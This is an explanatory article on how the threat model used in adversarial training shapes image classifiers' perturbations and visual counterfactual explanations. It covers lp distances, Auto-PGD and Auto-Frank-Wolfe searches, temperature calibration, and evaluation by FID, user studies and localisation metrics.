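# How adversarial training threat models shape the meaning of classifier perturbations

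## What does it mean for a classifier's perturbation to have meaning?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. A perturbation is a change to those numbers. Researchers have known for more than a decade that a perturbation too slight for anyone to notice can change a classifier's answer from confidently right to confidently wrong. They call the altered picture an adversarial example. With some classifiers, though, people can recognise what the perturbation adds. For example, changing a photograph of a cougar to raise the probability of "cheetah" makes spots appear on the coat. Whether a perturbation is recognisable in this way depends largely on how the classifier was trained, and in particular on which image changes it was trained to withstand.

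*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) alters a picture of a frog, in the format of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, until various classifiers label it a cat. The same limit on the size of the change applies to every classifier. BiT-M, a conventionally trained network that labels 97.4% of ordinary test images correctly, becomes highly confident in "cat" although the picture gains no cat features. RATIO, a network trained on images deliberately altered to mislead it, also becomes highly confident, but its altered picture does show features of a cat. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020), which introduced RATIO, had already reported that a conventionally trained classifier's confidence in the new class jumps immediately,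 while the only visible addition to the picture is high-frequency noise, a fine grain with no shape in it. Newer and larger models have the same problem. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) shows images that look like noise to people but that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, matches to "a photo of a bedroom".

### Measuring a change

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). To limit a change one needs a measure of its size, and the usual choice is an lp distance:

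$$\|x-y\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |x_i-y_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1 this adds up the absolute differences. With p = 2 it is ordinary straight-line length. As p grows without limit it becomes l-infinity, the largest single difference. These measures disagree about which changes are big:

| Change to a CIFAR-10 picture | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 3,072 values shift by 0.01 | 30.7 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
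| 100 values shift by 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| one value shifts by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The faint haze over the whole picture is the largest of the three changes when measured by l1 and the smallest when measured by l-infinity. The frog example allowed an l2 distance of up to 2.5, which is enough to flip six colour values from fully dark to fully bright, or to shift every value by about 0.045.

A damaging change can be found by following the gradient of the classifier's loss (a number that is high when the right class gets a low probability) with respect to the pixels. For each of the image's 3,072 colour values, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Even if each rate is small, changing many values together can have a large effect. Suppose the gap between the scores of two classes moves by 0.1 per unit of change in each value. Shifting one value by 8/255, a common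 l-infinity limit, moves the gap by 0.003. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255, each in its harmful direction, moves it by 9.6, which multiplies the odds between the two classes by about 15,000. A person may not notice any change in the picture. The gradient has one number for each colour value, so it can also be displayed as a picture.

### Training against the worst case

The set of changes that a classifier should withstand is its threat model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the starting point of training. They spoke of an "attack model", a set S of allowed perturbations around each image, and posed this problem:

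$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the change to the image and L for the loss. The inner maximisation is an attack, which searches for the allowed change that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is adversarial training, which adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under that change.

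Suppose a threat model allows only three changes to an image. Classifier A has a loss of 0.1 on the untouched image, and of 0.1, 0.3 and 4.0 under the three changes. Classifier B has a loss of 0.4 on the untouched image, and of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 under the changes. Ordinary training favors A because its loss on the untouched image is lower, while adversarial training favors B because its worst loss is lower. A real threat model allows far too many changes to try them all, so training uses a short gradient search to look for the worst one. Mądry and colleagues checked how much such a search might miss by restarting it from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. A worse change could still exist, but these results suggest it would be hard to find using gradients.

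The training threat model need not match the generation budget, which limits how far someone can later alter a picture to see what the classifier responds to. RATIO was trained to withstand l2 changes of at most 0.5, while the frog's budget was 2.5, five times as large.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after the worst change found within a stated threat model. Clean accuracy is the share it labels correctly when the images are unchanged. Augustin and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks against l2 changes of at most 0.5. Their adversarially trained network had 90.8% clean accuracy and 70.4% robust accuracy, while their plainly trained network had 96.2% and 0.0%.

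The word "found" matters in that definition because a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for CIFAR-10 and other image collections, the k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps 18.50% robust accuracy against the standard attack suite and 7.40% against a more persistent one. Each robust accuracy figure also applies to only one threat model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's entries average 76.36% for the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers tested against l2 changes of 0.5, and 53.44% for the 98 tested against l-infinity changes of 8/255. These averages can't be used to rank the two groups of classifiers, because the l-infinity test is harsher.

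### What researchers saw in 2018 and 2019

Adversarial training began as a defence, and its effect on how perturbations look was a surprise. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, May 2018) showed images of the gradients of plain and adversarially trained networks. The plain networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other features that people use, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping.

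Tsipras and colleagues also ran the attack far past the training radius, and the robust networks' altered images began to resemble members of another class. Blending the original with the altered image produced a fairly smooth transition between the two classes. Their paper credits a precursor by Ross and Doshi-Velez, who penalised large gradients during training and found that attacked images of digits and letters came to resemble the target character. Tsipras and colleagues called their experiments on gradients exploratory, and they offered pictures as evidence without measuring what people saw in them.

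In June 2019, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used this effect to generate and edit images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. To make an image of a class, they drew a random starting picture from a simple statistical fit to that class's photographs, then altered it within an l2 limit to raise the class's score. Small variations of this procedure filled in missing regions, turned horses into zebras, sharpened low-resolution images and made hand-drawn sketches look more like photographs. No part of the procedure was trained to generate images, and the ImageNet classifier used for the samples was only 45% accurate over its 1,000 classes.

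Santurkar and colleagues' ImageNet samples beat those of BigGAN, then a leading image generator, on Inception Score but did much worse on FID. Inception Score rewards images that a second network classifies with confidence, and their samples reached 259.0 against BigGAN's 233.1. FID compares the images' statistics with those of real photographs, and lower is better. Their samples got 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain the mismatch by saying that their samples are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to produce confident answers in other networks as well.

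Later work assumes this effect holds. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) adversarially trains the classifier that steers an image generator towards a class. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) measures the distance between images with adversarially trained networks.

### Adversarial example or counterfactual?

If the altered frog image looks like a cat, it is odd to say that the change fooled the classifier. Another body of research calls such an image a counterfactual explanation, which explains a decision by giving the closest input that would have received a different one. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if their salary had been €5,000 higher and they had one fewer outstanding loan.

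Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes both searches as one problem:

$$\underset{x'}{\arg\min}\; d(x,x') + \lambda\, d'\big(f(x'),\,y_{des}\big)$$

The first term penalises distance from the original input x. The second penalises any gap between the classifier's output f(x′) and the desired answer, and λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The formula is the same whether its user wants to explain the classifier or to trick it. When applied to the bank's model, it may return the higher salary, or it may equally return two extra pets on the application form, which the bank is unlikely to check.

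Wachter and colleagues, who brought counterfactual explanations into machine learning in 2017, described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name". In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) accepted that the two are formally equivalent and asked why only counterfactual explanations seem to explain anything. They attributed the difference to the semantics of the inputs, arguing that "salary" means something to an applicant, while one colour value among thousands means nothing to anybody. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) extended the formal comparison, giving conditions under which popular methods from the two fields coincide and upper bounds on how much their results can differ.

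Freiesleben disagrees that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing. Suppose a classifier is always right. The nearest image to a given 3 that it labels 9 is then a real 9 that resembles the 3. Such a classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, because an example is adversarial only if the classifier's new label is wrong. Freiesleben adds a lesser difference, that a counterfactual should be as close to the original as possible, whereas an attack only has to be close enough.

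This fits images better than the appeal to semantics does, because robust classifiers yield readable changes even though these are made of the same meaningless colour values. Augustin and colleagues count an altered image as adversarial only if an ideal observer would still give it the original label without hesitation. By that standard, the large changes that robust classifiers produce are no longer adversarial, since the true class has changed or become ambiguous. A visual counterfactual is an image changed within a generation budget so that the classifier assigns it to a target class with high confidence. Whether it is also an adversarial example depends on how the ideal observer would label it.

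Even small perturbations can change what people see in an image. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a small human study on CIFAR-10 images that an attack had altered by at most 8/255 in l-infinity. It estimates that the original label no longer suits about 10% of such images. A benchmark that keeps the original labels for these images can therefore count a classifier's answer as an error when it matches what people see.

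A robust classifier cannot stand in for the observer either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images that each split a pair of robust ImageNet classifiers between two classes, and had 60 people choose between the same two. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time, while each of the four classifiers did so between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be near 50%, because when two classifiers disagree over two options, exactly one of them matches the person. A comparison with 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, is more informative. They matched individual people 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. All these networks come from l-infinity training or its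 leaderboard, so the result is weaker evidence about classifiers with l2 robustness.

### Four kinds of training, two questions

Robustness comes in more than one kind, and Boreiko and colleagues compared classifiers from four families of training:

- Training against lp attacks is the scheme of Mądry and colleagues, with a search for the worst change within an l2, l1 or l-infinity distance of each image.
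- Perceptual adversarial training runs a similar search but measures distance in the internal activations of a neural network, which should track the differences people perceive.
- Training against common corruptions prepares a classifier for ordinary degradations such as blur, fog and compression, with no adversary involved.
- Noise training adds random noise to the images and likewise never searches for the worst case.

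We can ask whether each family's perturbations add recognisable features of the target class (class specificity) and whether the whole altered image looks like a real photograph (realism).

A change can easily be realistic without being class-specific. The plain classifier's altered frog image may still pass for a photograph, but one of a frog. Statistical scores can reward such changes, and Boreiko and colleagues warn that a method that barely alters ordinary test images would get the best FID.

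Perturbations also often add meaningful features without looking realistic. On ImageNet, an l2 budget tends to put the right features on the animal but also disturb the background, and an l1 budget can leave isolated pixels in garish colours. When Boreiko and colleagues showed 18 machine-learning researchers altered versions of 94 images, the participants judged that l2 changes had introduced meaningful features of the target class 64.0% of the time, but judged the images realistic only 33.8% of the time. With the same classifier, a budget between l1 and l2 raised realism to 38.2% and barely changed meaningfulness, at 63.1%. The panel was small and expert, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap between the two judgements is wide.

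Some failures on both counts have little to do with training. In the worst-rated case in that study, the goal was to turn a paddle into a bearskin, the tall fur hat. No version succeeded, because the perturbation budget was too small for so large a change.

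## How is a visual counterfactual computed?

Making a visual counterfactual is a search through images. The classifier stays fixed while an algorithm adjusts the colour values of one picture, raising the probability of the target class as far as a limit on the change allows. Boreiko and colleagues adopt a form of the problem that Augustin and colleagues had used:

$$\hat{x} \;=\; \underset{x\in[0,1]^d,\;\; \|x-x_0\|_p\le\epsilon}{\arg\max}\;\; \log \hat p(k\mid x)$$

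Here x₀ is the original image with its d colour values, k is the target class, p̂(k | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to k, and ε is the radius. The allowed images are those in a ball of this radius around x₀ whose colour values all lie between 0 and 1. The target can also be the class that the classifier already prefers, in which case the result shows what would make the classifier more confident in its answer.

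Freiesleben's formula, quoted earlier, has no such limit and weighs distance against the classifier's answer. Boreiko and colleagues write such a formula with a weight λ on the distance, but prefer the radius because λ has no direct interpretation. Suppose the distance is l2 and, near the original, the log-probability rises by g for each unit of distance in the steepest direction. Moving away then improves the formula's value only if g is larger than λ. With λ = 1, a classifier with g = 20 yields a large change, while one with g = 0.5 leaves the image unchanged. A radius of 2.5 limits the change to the same distance for both.

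A weight that works well for one picture can also work badly for another. In a side experiment with an image generator, Boreiko and colleagues found that a distance weight of 0.2 worked best for turning a cougar into a cheetah and 0.025 for turning a fig into a pineapple. No setting they tried worked well for turning a coral reef into a valley. Weighted sums are still used, however. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines a classification loss with two penalties on change and stops once the target probability reaches a threshold.

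A drawback of searching within a fixed radius is that the search tends to use the full radius even when a smaller change would be enough, because it returns the most confidently classified image in the ball, which may not be the closest image that changes the prediction.

### Climbing the gradient with Auto-PGD

Augustin and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, so in practice a counterfactual is the best image that a limited search happened to find. The basic search is projected gradient ascent, usually called PGD after its mirror image, projected gradient descent. It repeats four steps:

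1. Compute the gradient of the target's log-probability with respect to the colour values.
2. Move the picture some distance in that direction.
3. If the picture has left the ball, move it back to the nearest point inside. For l2 this means shrinking the whole change until its length is ε, and for l-infinity it means clipping each colour value's change to ε.
4. Clip every colour value to the range from 0 to 1.

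If the classifier is almost certain that it sees a cougar and the target is "cheetah", the gradient in step 1 is very nearly the gradient of the cheetah score minus the cougar score. The search therefore strengthens the evidence for the target while weakening the evidence for the original class.

It is difficult to choose how far to move in step 2. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that with a fixed step size, the search levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and steps that small don't improve the results. The paper's solution, Auto-PGD, explores the ball with large steps, starting at 2ε, the width of the ball, and shortens them when progress slows. It also adds momentum by combining 75% of each newly computed move with 25% of the previous one.

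Auto-PGD decides whether to halve the step at fixed checkpoints, which come closer together as the search goes on. Under the published rule, a search of 75 iterations has checkpoints at iterations 17, 31, 43, 53, 60, 66 and 70. The algorithm halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the objective. Between iterations 17 and 31, for example, at least 11 of the 14 moves must raise it to avoid a halving. The algorithm also halves the step if it did not do so at the last checkpoint and the best value has not improved since. This second test catches a search that climbs for many moves and then falls back without improving on its best value. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image so far.

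Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 classifiers trained for l-infinity robustness. With the usual cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers. It lowered average robust accuracy to 54.00%, against 54.84% for the most successful ordinary version. This gain is small and was measured with attacks that aim for any wrong label. Auto-PGD's practical advantage is that nobody has to tune a step length for each classifier. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still uses Auto-PGD and describes the number of iterations as the method's only free parameter.

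### Auto-Frank-Wolfe for l1.5 balls

Auto-PGD needs a fast way to find the nearest point in the ball. Formulas exist for l2 and l-infinity, and an efficient procedure exists for l1, but Boreiko and colleagues had neither for the distances in between. They wanted to use l1.5, so they adapted the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which never has to move an image back into the ball.

Each iteration starts by replacing the log-probability with a straight-line approximation at the current image, in which every colour value contributes its gradient entry times its change. The algorithm then finds the allowed image s that maximises this approximation. This is usually far from the current picture, at the edge of the allowed region. The next picture is a mixture:

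$$x^{k+1} = (1-\gamma^k)\,x^k + \gamma^k s^k$$

The ball and the valid colour range are both convex, so every point on the line between two allowed images is also allowed, and the mixture needs no correction.

Boreiko and colleagues proved that s has a closed form for any p above 1. Write wᵢ for the gradient entry of colour value i, and rᵢ for the room that this value has, starting from the original picture, before it reaches 0 or 1 in the direction of wᵢ. The best change to the original is

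$$\delta_i \;=\; \operatorname{sign}(w_i)\,\min\left\{\, r_i,\; \left(\frac{|w_i|}{p\,\mu}\right)^{\frac{1}{p-1}} \right\}$$

Each value moves in the direction that raises the target's probability, and moves further the larger its gradient entry is, unless it reaches the end of the colour range first. A single number μ scales all the changes, and a larger μ makes them smaller. The algorithm picks the μ at which the combined length of the changes is exactly ε, which takes little more than sorting a list. If all the values can reach their limits with a combined change shorter than ε, they do.

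Earlier Frank-Wolfe attacks ignored the colour range at this stage and clipped the picture afterwards, which wastes perturbation budget. A value that starts at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, and clipping discards any increase beyond that. The formula lets other values use that distance instead. In tests by Boreiko and colleagues, the formula gave a small but consistent improvement.

The mixing weight γ is M/(2 + √k), where k counts iterations from 0 and M starts at 2, so the weight shrinks as the search proceeds. The first iteration moves all the way to s, the second moves two thirds of the way, and the last of 75 would move about 19% of the way if M never changed. At its checkpoints, the algorithm applies the same two tests as Auto-PGD and cuts M by a quarter if either indicates that the step should be smaller. An appendix to the same work gives the weight as M/√(k + 2), which would be 1.41 in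 the first iteration and overshoot the ball, so the first formula is probably the better one for reimplementing the method.

On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, Boreiko and colleagues compared this scheme, Auto-Frank-Wolfe, with versions whose weights were constant or followed a fixed schedule. Auto-Frank-Wolfe reached the highest log-probability with 75 iterations and the second highest with 25 or 125. On l2 balls, where Auto-PGD also works, Auto-PGD reached only slightly higher probabilities than Auto-Frank-Wolfe over 10,000 images. A visible difference between l1.5 and l2 counterfactuals is therefore unlikely to come from the choice of search algorithm.

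### How the distance shapes the change

If we ignore the limits on colour values, the formula makes each change proportional to its gradient entry raised to the power 1/(p − 1), because enlarging a change δ uses up the budget at a rate proportional to δ to the power p − 1. Under l2, this rate rises as a value moves further, so it is more effective to spread the change across values. Under l1, the rate is constant, so the whole budget goes to the value with the largest gradient entry.

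Take a picture with just two colour values, whose gradient entries are 4 and 1, and a radius of 1:

| Distance | Power 1/(p − 1) | Ratio of the changes | Size of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | no limit | everything on the larger | 1 and 0 |
| l1.5 | 2 | 16:1 | 0.99 and 0.06 |
| l2 | 1 | 4:1 | 0.97 and 0.24 |
| l-infinity | 0 | 1:1 | 1 and 1 |

The l1.5 and l2 rows differ more for a real picture than they do here, because a real picture has many weak gradient entries. Suppose 10,000 colour values on an animal have gradient entries of 4, and 140,000 values in the background have entries of 1. Under l2, the background gets 78% of the change summed over all values. Under l1.5 it gets 47%, and under l1 it gets none as long as the animal's values can still change.

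These ratios describe one step, and the gradient changes as the image does. But if a search stops at a point where no small allowed move would help, the total change from the original image obeys the same formula, with w as the gradient at the final image.

An l1 budget produces scattered pixels with extreme colours because colour values are limited to a fixed range. The best l1 step pushes the value with the largest gradient entry to the end of its range, then does the same with the next largest, until the budget runs out. Boreiko and colleagues chose l1.5 as a compromise between these scattered changes and the diffuse changes of l2, and their user study and measurements against object outlines mostly favour it.

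### Making confidences comparable

A counterfactual comes with a confidence, such as "cheetah, 0.97", but raw confidences aren't comparable across classifiers, which can differ in calibration. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a classifier calibrated if its confidences match its accuracy, so that about 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 are right. They found that large modern networks tend to be overconfident. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce its loss further only by becoming more certain.

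To measure the mismatch, they sort predictions into bins by confidence and take the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here Bₘ is the m-th bin and n is the total number of predictions. The fix they recommend, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's class scores by one number T before turning them into probabilities. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it, but the ranking of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) adds that temperature scaling removes a major confounder when comparing models.

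Boreiko and colleagues choose T for each classifier by minimising this error on images held out from training. T is 1.02 for BiT-M, the conventionally trained network from the frog example, 1.31 for a network trained against common corruptions, and 0.42 for RATIO. If the last two each choose between two classes with a score gap of 2, both have a raw confidence of 0.88. After scaling, confidence is 0.82 for the corruption-trained network and 0.99 for RATIO.

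RATIO's low T comes from its training. Augustin and colleagues explain that half of its training images belong to none of the classes, and that the network learns to spread its probability evenly over those, which also makes it underconfident on ordinary images. T also depends on the training radius. In a series of CIFAR-10 networks that Boreiko and colleagues trained against l2 changes, it fell from 1.49 at radius 0.1 to 0.79 at radius 1. Without scaling, a comparison of training threat models would partly reflect differences in the networks' confidence.

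Scaling reduced RATIO's calibration error on CIFAR-10 from about 25% to about 5%, but did not eliminate it. A more important limit is that the held-out images are ordinary photographs, unlike counterfactuals. BiT-M is nearly calibrated even without scaling, yet it is highly confident that the altered frog is a cat.

### Choosing the generation budget

Boreiko and colleagues ran each search for 75 iterations from each of 5 random starts and kept the image with the highest target probability. Augustin and colleagues used 500 steps of Auto-PGD. The same radius allows different changes depending on the distance and the picture size, so the table lists the radii that Boreiko and colleagues used, with two examples of changes that use each radius in full. The ImageNet rows assume pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 150,528 colour values.

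| Pictures | Distance and radius | Equal shift of every value | Values it can flip from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 2.5 | 0.045 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | l1.5, 6 | 0.028 | 14 |
| ImageNet | l2, 12 | 0.031 | 144 |
| ImageNet | l1.5, 50 | 0.018 | 353 |
| ImageNet | l1, 400 | 0.003 | 400 |

A radius of 12 allows a smaller shift per colour value than the radius of 2.5, which helps explain why some ImageNet changes are out of reach. Boreiko and colleagues chose the l1.5 and l2 radii for ImageNet to be comparable, and the l1.5 counterfactuals had an average l2 length of 11.0.

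As with the frog, the generation radius is usually much larger than the training radius. The l2-trained ImageNet classifier had a training radius of 3 and a generation radius of 12. The gap is proportionally smaller for l1. The ImageNet classifier that Boreiko and colleagues used most was fine-tuned against multiple norms, with an l1 radius of 255, and its l1 generation radius was 400. The type of distance can also differ, as when counterfactuals are generated with l1.5 changes, which none of these classifiers trained against.

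The generation budget has to be larger than the training radius because adversarial training trains a classifier to keep its prediction unchanged within that radius, while a counterfactual requires the prediction to change. RATIO trained at l2 radius 0.5 correctly labels 73% of CIFAR-10 test images under the worst perturbation found at that radius, and 44% at radius 1. Augustin and colleagues generated counterfactuals at radii from 0.5 to 3 and saw features of the target class appear from a radius of about 1.

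No single radius suits every image. Boreiko and colleagues could not turn a soccer ball into a tennis ball even with an l1.5 radius of 100, twice their usual budget. The soccer ball's black and white pixels lie at the corners of the colour range, far from yellow. The calibrated confidence stayed below 80%, whereas successful counterfactuals typically reach 97% or more, so a low final confidence can indicate this kind of failure. They recommend letting users vary the radius and watch the image change.

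Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, instead chose for each image the smallest l1.5 radius out of 50, 75, 100 and 150 that raised the classifier's confidence in the target class to 0.90. They often needed the larger radii, and the resulting images often looked unrealistic. Choosing the radius per image is reasonable for explaining one classifier's decision, but a fixed radius is fairer for comparing classifiers. Otherwise, a classifier whose confidence rises slowly gets a bigger change, and its images may look different for that reason alone.

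## How can one measure whether a change is class-specific and realistic?

The classifier's own confidence can't settle either point, since BiT-M was highly confident in a cat that nobody else could see. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, define what a better test would have to check. They call an altered image x′ plausible if

$$q_k(x') \ge \tau$$

where q_k is the probability density of real images of the target class k and τ is a fixed threshold. A frog photograph with faint noise on it has a low density among cat photographs, and so does a cat covered in garish speckles, so this one condition covers both class specificity and realism. But nobody knows q_k for photographs. Researchers have only samples from it, and every measure in use puts something computable in place of the density.

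### Comparing sets of images with FID

FID passes two sets of images through Inception-V3, a network trained to classify photographs, and records its internal activations, called features. It then compares the mean μ and the covariance Σ (how the features spread and vary together) of the real set r with those of the counterfactual set c:

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_c\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_c-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_c)^{1/2}\big)$$

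With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on real photographs, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 on counterfactuals, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2.

Stray coloured pixels and background haze raise the FID because they shift the features of the whole set. But the formula does not include the target class, so unmodified test photographs would get a nearly perfect score.

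Boreiko and colleagues made 10,000 counterfactuals per classifier from CIFAR-10 test images. To give every classifier the same task, they aimed each image at the class that an ensemble of all the compared classifiers ranked second. With an l1.5 budget, BiT-M had an FID of 12.2, about the same as RATIO's 11.7 (lower is better). But the search for BiT-M had reached maximum confidence well inside the l1.5 ball, so the images changed very little. With an l2 budget, BiT-M's FID was 55.4. Boreiko and colleagues call the good l1.5 score an artefact and warn that FID needs "great care".

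Their remedy is to run the same test on images from outside the training distribution. For CIFAR-10 they used the first 10,000 images of 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 comes. For ImageNet they used ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, two sets of images that ImageNet classifiers tend to get wrong. The target is the class the ensemble predicts for the starting image. These starting images don't have the statistics of the training images, so they must change substantially to get a good score. With these images and the l1.5 budget, BiT-M's FID was 62.7 and RATIO's was 30.4.

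Boreiko and colleagues then average the in-distribution and out-distribution scores because, when they looked at the images, the average seemed to reflect quality best. Two of the printed l1.5 averages don't match their rows. BiT-M's is printed as 42.5, but its row averages about 37, and RATIO's is printed as 19.5, but its row averages about 21. The order is the same either way.

Average FID can still favour small changes. Boreiko and colleagues report that a network trained on noise makes minimal l2 changes with few features of the target class, yet its average FID is 30.5, better than the 34.9 of a strongly l2-robust network whose counterfactuals they count among the best. The noise-trained network scores better on both kinds of starting image, so a lead of a few FID points is poor evidence of class specificity.

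FID also depends on which real images are used for the comparison. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) calculates it by comparing the altered images with their own originals, which favours small changes by construction. In the paper's ImageNet tests, the only robust classifier scored 1.87, worse than the 1.18 of a network with random weights, which can't recognise anything. Each score was also computed from groups of 50 images and 64 features, which is too few images to estimate how the features vary together, and the scale differs from that of Boreiko and colleagues. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* instead uses training photographs of the target class as the real set. An untouched cat photograph then scores badly when the target class is dog, so this version of FID reflects class specificity as well as realism.

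### Asking people

People can judge both properties directly. In the user study by Boreiko and colleagues, each of the 94 images came in three versions, made with the same robust ImageNet classifier but different generation budgets. For each of three descriptions, participants could tick any number of versions or none. The table gives the share of ticks:

| Description | l1 | l1.5 | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
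| realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| introduces meaningful features of the target class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| subtle, yet understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

The budgets rank in the same order by realism rating as by FID, which for this classifier averages 14.8 with l1.5, 15.5 with l2 and 22.6 with l1. This is mild support for FID, as it rests on three budgets and one classifier. The two best-rated cases were a promontory turned into a volcano and a hummingbird turned into a brambling, a kind of finch. In both, the original already has much of the target's shape. One of the two worst was a lakeside turned into a geyser.

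Another version of the paper, with the same numbers of people and images, gives higher percentages, such as 49.4% for the realism of l1.5 changes. The order of the three budgets is the same for every description, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages themselves. The number of images also limits precision. If participants agreed perfectly about every image, the study would have only 94 independent votes, and a percentage near 36% would have a standard error of about 5 points. The 4.4-point gap in realism between l1.5 and l2 is therefore much less certain than the gap of more than 25 points in meaningfulness between l1 and the other two.

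The wording of the questions can also affect the answers. The question about meaningful features names the target class, so someone looking for cheetah features may accept a few dark blotches that they would never have called a cheetah unprompted. "Subtle, yet understandable" combines two requirements, so a missing tick may mean that the change was too strong or that it made no sense. Machine-learning researchers have also seen many adversarial images, and may notice artefacts that other people would miss.

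### Where the change falls

If a change turns a Samoyed into a Pomeranian, most of it should be on the dog. Boreiko and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-S, a collection of ImageNet photographs with masks that mark which pixels belong to the object. They used 2,048 images that contain a single class and one connected object, and chose the targets using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. For each pixel they added up the absolute changes in its three colour values, then divided by the total for the picture. The result is a map of shares that sum to 1, from which they computed three numbers:

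- **Expected distance** is the average distance from a changed pixel to the nearest pixel of the object, weighted by the pixel's share of the change.
- **Mass inside the mask** is the share of the change that falls on the object.
- **Intersection over union** starts by collecting the most-changed pixels until they account for 95% of the change. It then divides the number of pixels that lie in both this set and the mask by the number that lie in at least one of them.

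The expected distance averaged 14.4 pixels for l1.5 changes and 21.2 for l2 changes, with 57% and 45% of the change, respectively, inside the mask. The intersection over union was 0.38 for l1.5, 0.35 for l2 and 0.05 for l1. The l1 changes are well placed on the object but touch so few pixels that they cover hardly any of it.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how large the objects are. If an object fills 40% of the image and the change is an even haze over the whole image, then 40% of the change lies inside the mask and the intersection over union is about 0.39, slightly above the l1.5 result. The l1.5 and l2 figures can still be compared with each other because they come from the same images.

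A more basic limit is that the expected distance ignores both the size of the change, which is divided out, and its appearance. Faint adversarial noise confined to the dog would get an excellent expected distance. In the Samoyed example, the l1 change lies on average 0.04 pixels from the dog, but the classifier's confidence in "Pomeranian" reaches only 0.33, compared with 0.99 for the l2 change, whose expected distance is 77.8 pixels. Boreiko and colleagues also note that an ideal counterfactual may have to alter some pixels outside the object, so a larger distance isn't always a fault. Localisation is therefore useful for detecting disturbed backgrounds, but it doesn't show whether the target class has appeared.

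### Asking other classifiers

Väth and colleagues use other networks as a cheap substitute for human judges. For n altered images c(x), they compute the share that the classifier f assigns to the target class k, and the share that an independent "oracle" classifier o assigns to it:

$$\text{TA}=\frac1n\sum_x \mathbb 1[f(c(x))=k], \qquad \text{OTA}=\frac1n\sum_x \mathbb 1[o(c(x))=k]$$

Väth and colleagues call these target accuracy and oracle target accuracy. High target accuracy with low oracle target accuracy suggests adversarial examples. An older measure, the oracle score, is how often f and o agree on any class. They reject it because it also rises when an alteration fails and both networks still give the original class.

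The counterfactuals came from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The gradient of the classifier under test steered this process. The starting pictures were 50 validation images from each of six ImageNet classes. In the main comparison, each class had a closely related target class, such as leopard for cheetah and carbonara for mashed potato.

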